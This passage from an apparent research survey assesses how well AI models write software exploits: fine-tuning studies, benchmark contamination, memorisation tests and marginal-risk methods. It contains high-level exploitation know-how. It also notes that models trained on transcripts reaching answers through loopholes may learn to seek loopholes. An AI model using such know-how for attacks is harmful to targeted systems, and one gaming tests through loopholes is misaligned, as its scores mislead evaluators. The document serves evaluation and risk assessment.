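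METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. Two of those six concerned a single biology test that METR expected the overall judgement to depend on. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR counts eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. In that one, METR asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI carried out five of the seven suggestions for bringing out more of the model's ability, but only two of the six for additional tests.

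The review gives some assurance that OpenAI took reasonable steps within the time it allowed. It is much weaker evidence of whether a better attempt at cyber training would have succeeded. METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

### Do the two studies really disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the number of attempts. Wei and colleagues compare one attempt before their changes with many attempts after. OpenAI's puzzle scores allow twelve attempts both before and after training, so the baseline already includes any benefit from repetition. In Wei and colleagues' results, the best method adds less than one percentage point when the model gets ten attempts both before and after, and self-training adds nothing measurable when it gets one. The two studies therefore found much the same effect from fine-tuning itself, despite their different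 costs.

Difficulty also mattered. Wei and colleagues tested the unmodified Qwen model on two harder collections as well, and this table shows the results when they allowed 30 steps instead of ten.

| Collection | Solved with 10 steps | Solved with 30 steps | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF, 36 school-level puzzles | 17.3 | 20.9 | 10 | 21% |
| NYU CTF, 200 university-level puzzles | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 33% |
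| Cybench, 40 competition puzzles | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 25% |

The relative gain is largest on NYU CTF, where the model still failed 193 of 200 puzzles. Wei and colleagues could have reported a large percentage gain if they had used that collection for their main result, even though the model remained almost useless.

Self-training also has little data to use on hard tasks, because it learns only from successful attempts. A model that solves 3 per cent of its practice puzzles would produce one or two useful transcripts from a set of 54. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem if it rewards only complete solutions. An attacker who wants to train a model to write browser exploits therefore needs a model that can already write some, a stronger model to copy from, or rewards for partial progress.

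### How much the model has already learned

The explanation that Wallace and colleagues prefer, that gpt-oss had little left to learn from such training, is harder to test because neither study trained both kinds of model. Work from 2026 gives it some support. *CyberForge* (2026) fine-tuned small open models to repair security flaws and examined how their behaviour changed. A run can either test its repair or stop without testing it, so the overall score is

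score = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₂

where c is the share of runs in which the model tests a repair, q₁ is the success rate in those runs, and q₂ is the success rate in the others. In a model with 12 billion weights, fine-tuning raised c from 20.7 to 82.7 per cent but left q₁ flat. The original model had kept editing the code without checking whether the edits worked.

Suppose q₁ is 30 per cent and q₂ is 5 per cent. The change in c alone would raise the score from about 10 to 26 per cent, although the model would be no better at producing a correct repair once it reached testing. This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model the habit of testing its work, so a model that already has that habit, as most leading models do, would gain much less. But this explanation doesn't fit gpt-oss perfectly, because its typical failures, such as giving up too soon, were also bad habits, and OpenAI's training didn't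 fix them.

A larger model can still gain a lot from fine-tuning. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on security work, which raised the share of CyberGym tasks it solved in one attempt from 29.6 to 58.1 per cent. Both models had an hour per task, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. This is the strongest evidence here that specialised training can add more than OpenAI found, at least for tasks that only require crashing the program.

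Better habits may not account for all of that gain. *CyberFactory* also tested another model, GLM 5.2, with written instructions for analysing a flaw. With the instructions, the share of runs in which the model explored the code in the recommended way rose from 4 per cent to nearly all of them. Its score rose by only three points, from 43.3 to 46.5 per cent, although each run was limited to 15 minutes instead of an hour. If changing a model's habits adds so little to its score, the 28-point gain from training probably included some knowledge or skill as well. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because it involves two different models.

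Gains from smaller training sets fall in between. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) fine-tuned open models on 486 successful transcripts that two capable models had produced on 274 puzzles. The gains reached 11.6 percentage points on the same three collections that Wei and colleagues used. Imitating stronger models clearly helped here, whereas it did almost nothing for gpt-oss.

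Some of this improvement may not be hacking skill. As *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out, CTF-Dojo kept a transcript for training if it ended with the right answer, however the model had reached it. A model trained on a transcript that contains a lucky guess or a loophole may learn to look for more of them, which would raise its score on a test with similar loopholes. Wei and colleagues selected transcripts for self-training in the same way, so the concern applies to their work too.

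### Small models trained to write exploits

Training on puzzles or crashes doesn't show whether a small model can learn to write exploits. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the network company Cisco tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a single good graphics card. They trained it on exploits for more than 4,500 publicly catalogued flaws, after a stronger model had cleaned up the examples. They report that exploit quality improved by more than 42.5 per cent.

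GPT-5.2 scored each of those exploits out of 26 by comparing it with a published exploit for the same flaw. None of the exploits was run. The 42.5 per cent gain is for the 46 flaws that let an attacker run code on a remote machine, where the average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38. On the 22 path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, the average fell from 13.53 to 10.18. Across all 68 flaws, the average score rose by about 9 per cent.

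The marking scheme also rewards qualities an attacker doesn't need. Of the 2.80 marks gained on the remote-code flaws, 0.87 came from avoiding harmful side effects and 0.28 from better documentation. The mark for targeting, which measures whether the exploit addresses the right cause and software version, rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of five. An exploit can earn marks for clear code and sensible structure and still fail because of one wrong memory address. Chen and colleagues recommend running exploits as the main check in future work, with AI judges in a supporting role.

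*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 23.76 per cent from fine-tuning three larger Qwen models, measured on CyberGym, which doesn't test whether a model can complete an exploit.

These results give little reason to think that fine-tuning has yet turned a small model into a capable exploit developer. A model can learn to write text that resembles an exploit much more easily than it can learn to make the long series of corrections needed to get one working. Small models are still worth monitoring because an attacker can run one privately and cheaply for thousands of attempts.

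### Cyber versions of leading models

Developers can fine-tune their strongest models for security work, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes it as a version that refuses legitimate security work less often and can also analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI limited access to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

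The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber comes closer to isolating the effect of removing refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes it as trained mainly to be more permissive and not intended to be significantly more capable. In one of the company's examples, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a proof of concept for a published flaw. The version for vetted customers writes one but refuses to try it on a live target, which GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to do.

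The new model scored barely higher than standard GPT-5.5 on CyberGym. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports 81.9 per cent for the new model, and Analytics Insight's *GPT 5.5 Cyber Debuts with Better Security Benchmark Results, Greater Defense Potential* reports 81.8 per cent for the standard one, a difference of one or two tasks out of 1,507. OpenAI presumably tested the standard model without its usual filters, since they would have blocked many of the tasks. If so, the comparison shows that a more permissive model gains little when refusals don't lower the baseline score.

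A later release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI describes as more capable as well as more permissive, scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, according to Analytics Insight. That is 3.8 points above the standard model, or about 57 more tasks solved, and cuts failures by a fifth. The gain looks small partly because the standard model was already close to the top of the scale. CyberGym also ends once the model triggers a crash, so it can't measure whether the extra training improved the later steps of an exploit.

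Special cyber training might add little to a leading model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. A model that can already read large programs, use a debugger and correct its own mistakes has learned much of what a short course of cyber training would teach.

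This may be less true of exploits, judging by Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5, which had no deliberate training on offensive cyber tasks, was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws but not at finding them. The two models differ in other ways, so the missing training may not be the cause. If it is, general training provides most of the ability to find flaws, while exploiting them still depends on specific practice. Fine-tuning studies that measure puzzles and crashes would then understate how much a developer, or a well-funded attacker with open weights and a good supply of exploit tasks, could add.

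For most people who want to use a leading closed model, permission to use it without the default filters currently matters more than extra training, because those filters stopped GPT-5.5 from solving any of ExploitGym's tasks.

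## Do models solve these tasks from memory?

Fine-tuning is a deliberate way to teach a model about exploits, but ordinary training data already includes much public writing about them. Part of a model's test score may therefore come from remembered answers.

The best models of 2026 can exploit flaws they can't have read about, so memory doesn't explain all of their success. It is much less clear how many points memory adds to their scores on older flaws, because few testers have tried to measure it.

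### What a model might remember

A model trained on an exploit for the library kiosk may have memorized only that exploit, or it may have learned the general technique, which is to make the program reveal one address, calculate the others from it, and then overwrite the stored address. The technique works on a huge number of programs, though the model still has to find out how each one arranges its memory. When no learned technique fits, the model has to reason afresh. For instance, if the printing routine reveals nothing, it has to find another way to get an address.

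Models do reuse techniques. Lee and Brumley saw them draw on general patterns of flaws and ways of building primitives, much as a human researcher would. Wang and colleagues found that when models in ExploitGym got past V8's heap sandbox, they used methods that security researchers had already described in public.

The security company Calif used Claude to attack the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new browser. Claude had no earlier hacks of that engine to draw on, but the standard first steps for attacking other browsers worked there too, because fast JavaScript engines tend to have similar designs. Calif concludes that AI needs "prior art on the problem class, not on the target". If that is right, models should do worse on software with an unfamiliar design, but tests built on browsers and Linux can't show whether they do.

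It is harder to tell whether a model passed because it remembered the exploit for the specific flaw in the task. Memory may explain part of its success. A model can remember what caused a flaw, apply a standard technique, and work out the details itself.

### When a model recognises its target

Some models have recognised their targets. In a simulated network intrusion, Anthropic observed Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify a well-known demonstration application and recall its flaw. The model still had to use the flaw to move through the network, so memory helped only with initial access.

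Hack The Box, a website where people practise breaking into computers, offers a clearer case. Its older, "retired" machines have many public walkthroughs. In *how not to test llm models*, theartificialq (2026) describes using these machines to compare models. The results looked sensible at first, but then Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned a machine, recognised it from training, and based its plan on the known attack path instead of looking for one.

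Memory could have inflated the scores in this comparison substantially. A model earned 25 points each for finding the way in, using it, finding a route to full control, and taking that route. Half of the points therefore rewarded knowing the route, which a model could have memorized from a walkthrough. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated hacking tests, reports that at least one research team left Hack The Box out of its test for this reason.

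The easiest way to check for memorization is to ask the model. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes asking models, before the test began, whether they already knew each target machine. A better check is to give the model only the flaw's public identifier, without the code, and ask what causes the flaw and how an exploit would proceed. With no code to study, a correct and detailed answer must come mostly from memory.

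A wrong answer proves much less. Sonnet 4.6 recognised its target only after a scan had revealed some details, and it might have answered "no" if asked beforehand. A model may also refuse to answer. The method is therefore good for finding contaminated tasks but poor for showing that a task is clean. Even a model that recites an exploit correctly may then solve the task some other way.

Transcripts can reveal recall too, as they did in the programming tests by Ludwig and colleagues, but only if the model mentions it.

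### Flaws newer than the model

A model can't have memorised an exploit for a flaw that became public after its training data ends. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after every model's knowledge cutoff. Each model had three tries at each flaw and received the program before and after the patch, but no source code or internet access. To succeed, it had to start as an ordinary user and take full control of the machine.

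Mythos Preview succeeded on eight of the 21 flaws. The other models triggered many of them but never gained full control.

These results are close to those on older flaws. ExploitBench also gave models the patch and three runs, and the flaws Lee and Brumley discuss in detail date from 2023 and 2024. The table compares the three models that have figures in both studies.

| Model | Triggered, V8 (41 older flaws) | Triggered, Windows (21 new flaws) | Exploited, V8 | Exploited, Windows |
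|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 86% | 44% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 62% | 0% | 0% |

If the V8 scores came mainly from remembered exploits, one would expect the Windows scores to be far lower. But the two tests use different software, defences and graders, so memory could still have raised the V8 scores if the Windows flaws were easier to exploit for other reasons. The samples are also small. Eight successes out of 21 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 21 to 59 per cent, so a memory effect of 15 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

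A proper measurement would use one test with flaws disclosed before and after the model's training cutoff. It would need about 160 flaws from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 45 to 30 per cent at the usual significance level. ExploitGym, with 898 tasks, might be large enough, but Wang and colleagues don't report scores by disclosure date. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests the separate stages of a break-in, compares each flaw's disclosure date with each model's cutoff, but exploit development is only part of what it covers.

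Even a large drop could have another cause, since newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps with this. Suppose both models could have read about the flaws in group 1, but only the newer model could have read about those in group 2. Then

memory effect = (new₂ − old₂) − (new₁ − old₁)

where new₂ is the newer model's score on group 2, and so on. In an invented case, the newer model scores 50 per cent on group 1 and 45 on group 2, while the older one scores 40 and 25. The newer model leads by 10 points on flaws both could have read about and by 20 on flaws only it could have read about. The extra 10 points suggest memory, provided that its advantage in skill is the same in both groups. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for exploit development.

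Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts whose real exploits came to light after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models. The models had to find the flaw as well as exploit it, with up to eight attempts. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The sample is small, and although the models can't have memorised the thefts themselves, programmers often adapt contracts from older ones, so a flaw reported in 2026 may closely resemble one in the training data.

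ExploitGym describes only one such case, the V8 crash that GPT-5.4 turned into an exploit with the defences off. The flaw was first reported in October 2025, after the model's cutoff. Wang and colleagues chose the case to illustrate how a model approaches a task, so it shows that a model can succeed on a new flaw, but not how often that happens.

A cutoff date is also inexact, because the fix for a flaw in open-source software can appear in the public code before the repaired version comes out. The median gap was 19 days for the 18 Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues also studied. Windows is closed-source, so the patch is usually the first detailed clue, and the Windows test is less affected by this problem. On the Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each.

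Zero-days avoid the problem of dates almost entirely. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser. These successes can't come from published exploits, but without a count of failed attempts, readers can't calculate a success rate to compare with a test score.

### Rewritten and unpublished tasks

Testers can also change a known task until the remembered answer no longer fits, for example by renaming things, rearranging the code or changing the size of a memory area while keeping the flaw. A model that relies on a memorised exploit should then do worse. But if the tester runs only the new version, a failure could equally mean that the model could never solve such tasks.

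In 2025 researchers tested models on rewritten versions of practice labs, exercises that teach students to exploit simple programs. None of the models of the time could exploit the rewritten versions, but that result is now out of date.

All of the exploits in Heelan's experiments used an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. His own agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, had found the flaw, and no public exploit for it existed. The agents that wrote the exploits had to work out from the source code and by trial and error how to read and change the program's memory.

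The exploits used known gaps in the standard defences, so the models were reusing techniques, but the combinations of steps were new. For the hardest task, GPT-5.2 found a solution that Heelan had never seen and couldn't find online, though he suspects that some professionals know it and haven't written it down. QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than the engines in Chrome or Firefox, so these experiments don't show what the same models could do against those engines.

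Hacking competitions provide a regular supply of new tasks. At BSidesSF 2026, a security conference in San Francisco, 16 teams solved every puzzle. According to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), the top ten teams had fully automated the work, and most puzzles were solved within minutes of release. Claude Code and Codex could solve all but a few, which involved searching for public information. They solved hard exploitation puzzles that almost certainly no one would have solved a year earlier.

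No model could have read solutions to puzzles that were minutes old. But puzzle writers borrow ideas from one another, and a new puzzle may need only a familiar trick. The speed of the solutions fits that explanation, so these results are better evidence of which techniques a model knows than of its ability to invent one.

Some testers keep their tasks private. This keeps the answers out of public training data, but outsiders can't check how hard or original the tasks are. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, for example, is a private test of whether models can carry out long attacks with many decisions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models can now solve private challenges that earlier ones could not, including some that involve chaining several flaws together.

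Testers who publish their tasks can add a canary, a unique string of characters that developers can use to filter the tasks out of training data. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on the test. But a walkthrough that somebody writes later won't include the canary, and a model may learn more from the walkthrough than from the task itself.

Unpublished tasks also tend to become public. Heelan has put his exploits online. Lee and Brumley have published their test environments and the transcripts of every public model they tested, and they held back no flaws to keep them out of training data. Newer models may have learned from this material, which makes their ExploitBench scores harder to interpret than those of the models in the original study.

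### Does random grading rule out memory?

Lee and Brumley accept that models could have memorised exploits for the V8 flaws, which are public, but they give two reasons to doubt that this explains the scores. First, their random grading rejected all 429 submissions that contained a fixed address. Second, the transcripts they describe show models reading the patch, working out what had gone wrong and then building primitives.

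The 429 submissions provide little evidence about whether models solve these tasks from memory. Lee and Brumley call the addresses "leaked or guessed". Their standard example is 0x12345678, which looks like a placeholder that someone typed in. A leaked address is one the model read from the program during the run. A leaked or guessed address doesn't have to come from a published exploit.

A more basic weakness in the argument is that a model could pass all three rounds with an exploit it remembered. Because of ASLR, a good published exploit works out its addresses each time it runs, so the model could reproduce it and adapt it to the grader. Random grading catches copied numbers, but it doesn't catch a copied plan, including which objects to corrupt and in what order, and the plan is the valuable part of an exploit.

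A model can't pass ExploitBench by reciting a public exploit word for word. It has to do some work to adapt the exploit, because it must demonstrate each primitive to the grader through special functions that exist only in ExploitBench, and the last flag requires an action that ordinary exploits don't need.

Lee and Brumley say they have not proved the absence of memorisation in every case, but they claim their grading doesn't reward it. That claim is too strong if "memorisation" includes memorising the plan of an exploit.

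The automated review that found the 429 submissions may have left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most important model. The review examined 615 runs, but nine models with three runs at each of 41 flaws would make 1,107. The five models not made by Anthropic account for exactly 615.

The instructions make it harder to tell from the transcripts whether models relied on memory. Every model received a message saying that it had no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore anything it thought it knew. The task then gave the vulnerability's identifier, which is a strong cue for recalling it. A model that followed the message might have stopped using its memory, or it might only have stopped mentioning what it remembered.

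The length of the successful runs is some evidence that the model was not just recalling answers. Mythos Preview typically needed more than a hundred turns to run its own code, and typing out a known answer should take far fewer. But a model that remembered only the plan could still need that many turns to get the details right. Lee and Brumley could test this directly by comparing flaws with and without a public exploit. They already have the results to do so but have not published the comparison.

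### Exploits that nobody had published

Three vulnerabilities tested in ExploitBench provide better evidence than the grader does. Attackers had used one of them, CVE-2024-0519, before its discovery, but there was no public report or working proof of concept. Security researchers had tried to reproduce it for more than a year. Mythos Preview succeeded, according to Lee's case studies, which are excerpted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026). Lee read the model's transcripts to check for cheating and found that it tested ideas and fixed its mistakes like a fairly competent specialist.

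Brumley says this case shows Mythos Preview is "not just memorization". In the same Bugcrowd article, he credits the model with the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 that works on ordinary PC processors, which the people who reported the flaw had not achieved.

The third case is less clear. For CVE-2023-6702, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and rejected as too complicated. Lee knows of no public description of the technique, but the flaw itself was well known. TyphoonCon's *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (2024) announced a public talk on exploiting it with a success rate of nearly 100 per cent. Mythos Preview may have invented the technique, but it could have learned from public sources what the flaw does and that it can be exploited.

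Lee and Brumley picked these cases for being impressive, so the cases can't show what share of the 18 exploited flaws involved recall. The Decoder reports that the test includes other flaws with no public exploit or bug report, but it doesn't report how many of those Mythos Preview exploited.

A search of public sources also can't reveal everything a model has trained on. Bugcrowd, where Brumley works, sells AI developers training environments built from real flaws and exploits, in which models practise until they succeed. A model could have practised on a flaw that has no public write-up. There is no evidence that this happened with the flaws in ExploitBench, but only the developers could rule it out.

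### Tests with no answer key

Many ExploitGym tasks have no known exploit. Wang and colleagues point out that this reduces the risk of contamination, because a model can't memorise a solution that doesn't exist. The score is less protected than the test as a whole, because models probably fail most often on the flaws that nobody has managed to exploit. Tasks with a public solution may therefore be overrepresented among the successes.

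The Linux kernel tasks are the most likely to be solved from memory. Some of them come from Google's kernelCTF programme, where each entry has a working exploit and a detailed write-up. Wang and colleagues removed the exploitation details from what they gave the models, but the originals remained online. They regard success on the kernel tasks as an especially strong sign of skill. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22, but they don't say how many of those came from kernelCTF, where a model is most likely to have read the full answer.

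ExploitGym's AI judge is supposed to reject copies of public exploits. But ExploitGym doesn't list the public exploit among the judge's materials, so the judge may notice a copy only if it has also memorised the original. The judges did well when checked against human labels, but that check covered only whether an exploit used the intended flaw, and nobody has shown that the judge can recognise a remembered exploit.

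Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test with no answer key. The company released it in late June 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The model faces a real system, such as a phone, a router or a database, with its normal defences. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. It sets only the starting position and the goal, such as reading a phone's contacts after gaining control of its browser. Reaching the goal reveals a hidden string.

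Since the tasks use current software, success normally requires a flaw that isn't public. Some tasks use older versions with known flaws, and Irregular marks these separately because they measure a different ability.

When a task has no known solution, nobody can say in advance how hard it is or whether it is possible. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as the quality of the defences and how closely experts have already examined the code. It sorts the tasks into four bands, from easy to elite, and revises the estimates after seeing what the models did. This is somewhat circular, because the models' results help set the scale used to measure them.

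Partial progress also counts. In one set-up, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a real flaw, even if it never reaches the goal. Experts review the cases that an automatic check can't settle.

A test like this starts to go out of date once it turns up a flaw, because Irregular reports the flaw, the maker patches it, and the task becomes an N-day that later models can read about. Irregular therefore records each version of the test with its date, and compares models only if they ran on the same version at the same time. This rule excludes comparing a result from June with one from September, even on the same version, because someone may have published a useful flaw or technique in between.

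In the first runs, models solved some tasks and found previously unknown flaws in several products. On one phone, a model combined several flaws in a new way to reach private information. Irregular's first account gives no success rates, so we can't yet tell how much lower models score when they have nothing to remember. Its tasks also require models to find the flaw first, so a model could score low because it struggled to find the flaw, even if it could easily have written the exploit.

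## If the skill comes from training data, is the help less real?

If testers proved that a model had passed an exploit task from memory, many people would conclude that the pass was not evidence of uplift. They would reason that if the model is repeating public text, an attacker could find that text with a search engine and do just as well without the model.

A published exploit usually fits one version of a program, and adapting it to another takes scarce skill. This argument overlooks that by assuming that anyone who can find an exploit can also use it. Human experts also work from published techniques, and their help is still useful. Old material is useful to attackers too. Sanabria (2026) says in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers have little need for zero-days because flaws known for years keep them well supplied. But this also supports the argument that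 the help is less real, because these attackers evidently manage without a model.

### GPT-4 and the fifteen flaws

An early version of this dispute concerned GPT-4. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave the model 15 known flaws, mostly in web software, along with their public descriptions. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them within five attempts, and 40 per cent of its individual attempts succeeded. Nine other models and two free security tools exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it.

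GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff, so memory can't explain most of these successes. But the agent could search the web. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The official US vulnerability database linked to them. He argued that GPT-4 had probably just used existing code, and warned against assuming that a task requires AI because AI can do it.

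The drop from 87 to 7 per cent fits both accounts, because without a description the agent has to find the flaw itself and also doesn't know which exploit to search for. GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. This may be only weak evidence for Rohlf's account. If GPT-4 identified each of the five in just one attempt, it would be expected to exploit only two at its usual 40 per cent success rate, so one is not very surprising.

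Rohlf also gave GPT-4 a description without access to the web. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. This was a single informal trial, and an agent that could experiment on the target might have discovered the missing detail. Fang and colleagues didn't publish their agent's transcripts, which could show whether it had copied exploits.

Nobody measured what an attacker could have done without GPT-4. Fang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $8.80 per exploit, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. On those figures, GPT-4 saves an expert about $16 but doesn't change whether the expert succeeds. Half an hour may be a large underestimate. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) needed five to 24 hours to set up each vulnerable web application and reproduce an exploit.

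That later study, which Fang co-wrote, also makes the 87 per cent look unusual. It tested GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The best success rate with descriptions is 13 per cent in the paper's introduction but 25 per cent in its results and conclusion, where 13 per cent is the rate without descriptions. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects results on the same test, lists 12.5 per cent with descriptions and 10 per cent without.

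One of the successes in *CVE-Bench* closely matches Rohlf's account. A team of agents used sqlmap, a free program that finds and exploits database flaws, then tried 12 attacks of its own, all of which failed. The agents then went back to sqlmap, which extracted the data. Any attacker can download sqlmap, so the agents' main contribution was to run it and interpret the output.

Rohlf's account doesn't fit the strongest models of 2026. Xiao and colleagues tested Mythos Preview without internet access on flaws newer than its training data, so it had no public exploit to copy. It still built eight working Windows exploits. It may well have used techniques from its training, but it had to work out how to apply them.

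### Which attacker does a test imitate?

These experiments gave the models different information, so they imitated attackers in different situations.

| What the model receives | Attacker it resembles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A running application | An outsider who knows of no flaw in it | *CVE-Bench* without descriptions |
| A public description as well | Someone who has read the announcement but has no exploit | *CVE-Bench* with descriptions |
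| The program before and after the patch | Someone who compares the two on the day of the patch | Xiao and colleagues |
| The source code, a description and a triggering input | Someone who has found a crash or obtained a full bug report | ExploitGym |
| A description and web search | Someone who uses everything public | Fang and colleagues |

Zhu and colleagues call the test without descriptions of the flaws a "zero-day" setting, but the flaws are already public and new only to the agent. Extra information doesn't always help. One of their agents did better without descriptions because it could look for easier flaws than the ones described. In one case, it got in through a flaw in the login form.

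By default, ExploitGym provides an input that triggers the flaw and withholds the patch. This is unusual for an N-day attacker, who can often get the patch but not a triggering input. Google's automatic bug-finder had produced such inputs for many of the V8 flaws, but Google keeps them private, so Wang and colleagues recovered inputs from the tests published with the patches. This setup resembles the position of someone who has just found a new crash, or of a software maker deciding how urgently to fix one.

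Withholding an exploit from the task doesn't make a model resemble an attacker who lacks it if the model remembers the exploit from training. This is a serious problem for a test of attacks on the day a patch is released, when no exploit is public. It matters much less for attacks on a five-year-old flaw, since a real attacker could download the exploit.

### When a public exploit exists

Remembering that a flaw exists is far less useful than having an exploit that works. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* examined 30 runs against a web server with a flaw from 2021, using the same DeepSeek model in 15 different agent programs. The model identified the flaw in 25 runs but broke in during only eight. One agent program had a working exploit in its stored notes and succeeded every time, but it failed when the researchers removed the notes. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded more reliably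 without such notes.

A novice may gain almost nothing from AI if the public exploit works unchanged. Free tools such as Metasploit package many exploits for easy use, so the novice may need help only in choosing one. If the exploit doesn't fit the target, the model could turn certain failure into success. Suppose a published exploit for the library kiosk assumes sixteen memory cells for the name, but the target kiosk reserves twenty. A novice would see only a crash, while an expert would see that the stored address has moved.

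Even strong agents often couldn't make this kind of adjustment in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), which tested three of the best on 80 real flaws. Their exploit code could run without triggering the flaw. The agents handled simple software libraries well but consistently failed when the target required several connected services and a login.

If the target is the exact version for which a public exploit was written, a model can pass by reproducing that exploit, whether or not it could adapt it to a different target. The score then overstates the uplift for a novice who could have downloaded the same exploit. Testers could run the public exploit unchanged against each target and separately report the tasks where it works. They could also alter the target slightly so that the model has to adapt the exploit to pass.

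An expert with a public exploit would usually succeed without AI, so AI mainly saves them time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes uplift in the efficacy of attacks from uplift in their volume. The expert would gain mostly in volume, by adapting exploits to more targets in a week. The percentage of flaws exploited doesn't measure this gain, so time and cost per exploit are more useful results.

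### When no public exploit exists

AI could help a novice most when there is no ready-made exploit to download. Without AI, a novice has almost no chance of building a browser or Windows exploit, so nearly any chance they have with AI is uplift. This is true even if the model learned its techniques from public articles, because the novice couldn't have applied them without help.

Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each on average, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker no longer needs specialised expertise. That may be slightly too strong, because no novices took part. The researchers had prepared a test machine, converted the Windows programs into more readable code, and written scripts to run the model's attempts. A novice would have to do all this or get a model to do it. The score is still much better evidence of uplift than it would be if these bugs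 already had public exploits.

An expert could often build the exploit alone, but slowly. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. They estimate that Mythos Preview could have finished all eight Windows exploits before any machine on Microsoft's managed update service received the patch. The model could therefore help an expert who, working alone, would have finished only after the machines were patched.

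A test score can also understate what an expert gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scored zero for complete Windows exploits, but in several trials it built primitives for reading and writing memory and found a way past address randomisation. It failed to combine them. An expert might be able to finish the exploit and save days of work, while a novice would probably have nothing usable.

### The marginal-risk approach

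Policy researchers use the term marginal risk for the amount a model adds to the danger that already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a six-step method for assessing it in open-weight models. The assessor

1. identifies the threat and the likely attackers,
2. describes the risk without the model,
3. describes the existing defences,
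4. looks for evidence that the model adds risk,
5. considers how easily defenders could respond, and
6. states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

A model's help can be compared with that of web search, existing tools or closed models. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier misuse studies had left the analysis incomplete. They judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, partly because attackers already had tools for it. That judgement dates from February 2024 and doesn't cover writing exploits, so it is weak evidence about current models. But their method still applies, and under it a model that only repeats a downloadable exploit duplicates an existing risk.

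*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

The result depends heavily on whether the baseline includes earlier AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about this. If p₀ is an attacker's chance of success without modern AI, and p₁ to pₙ are the chances with each successive model, then

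pₙ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)

Suppose five models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by six percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, but the attacker's chance has risen by 30 points in total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to use earlier models as the baseline for open-weight releases.

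*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors marginal over total risk for cyberattacks, because these attacks would happen without AI too. This is reasonable if developers report how much a model increases risk compared with both earlier models and a world without modern AI.

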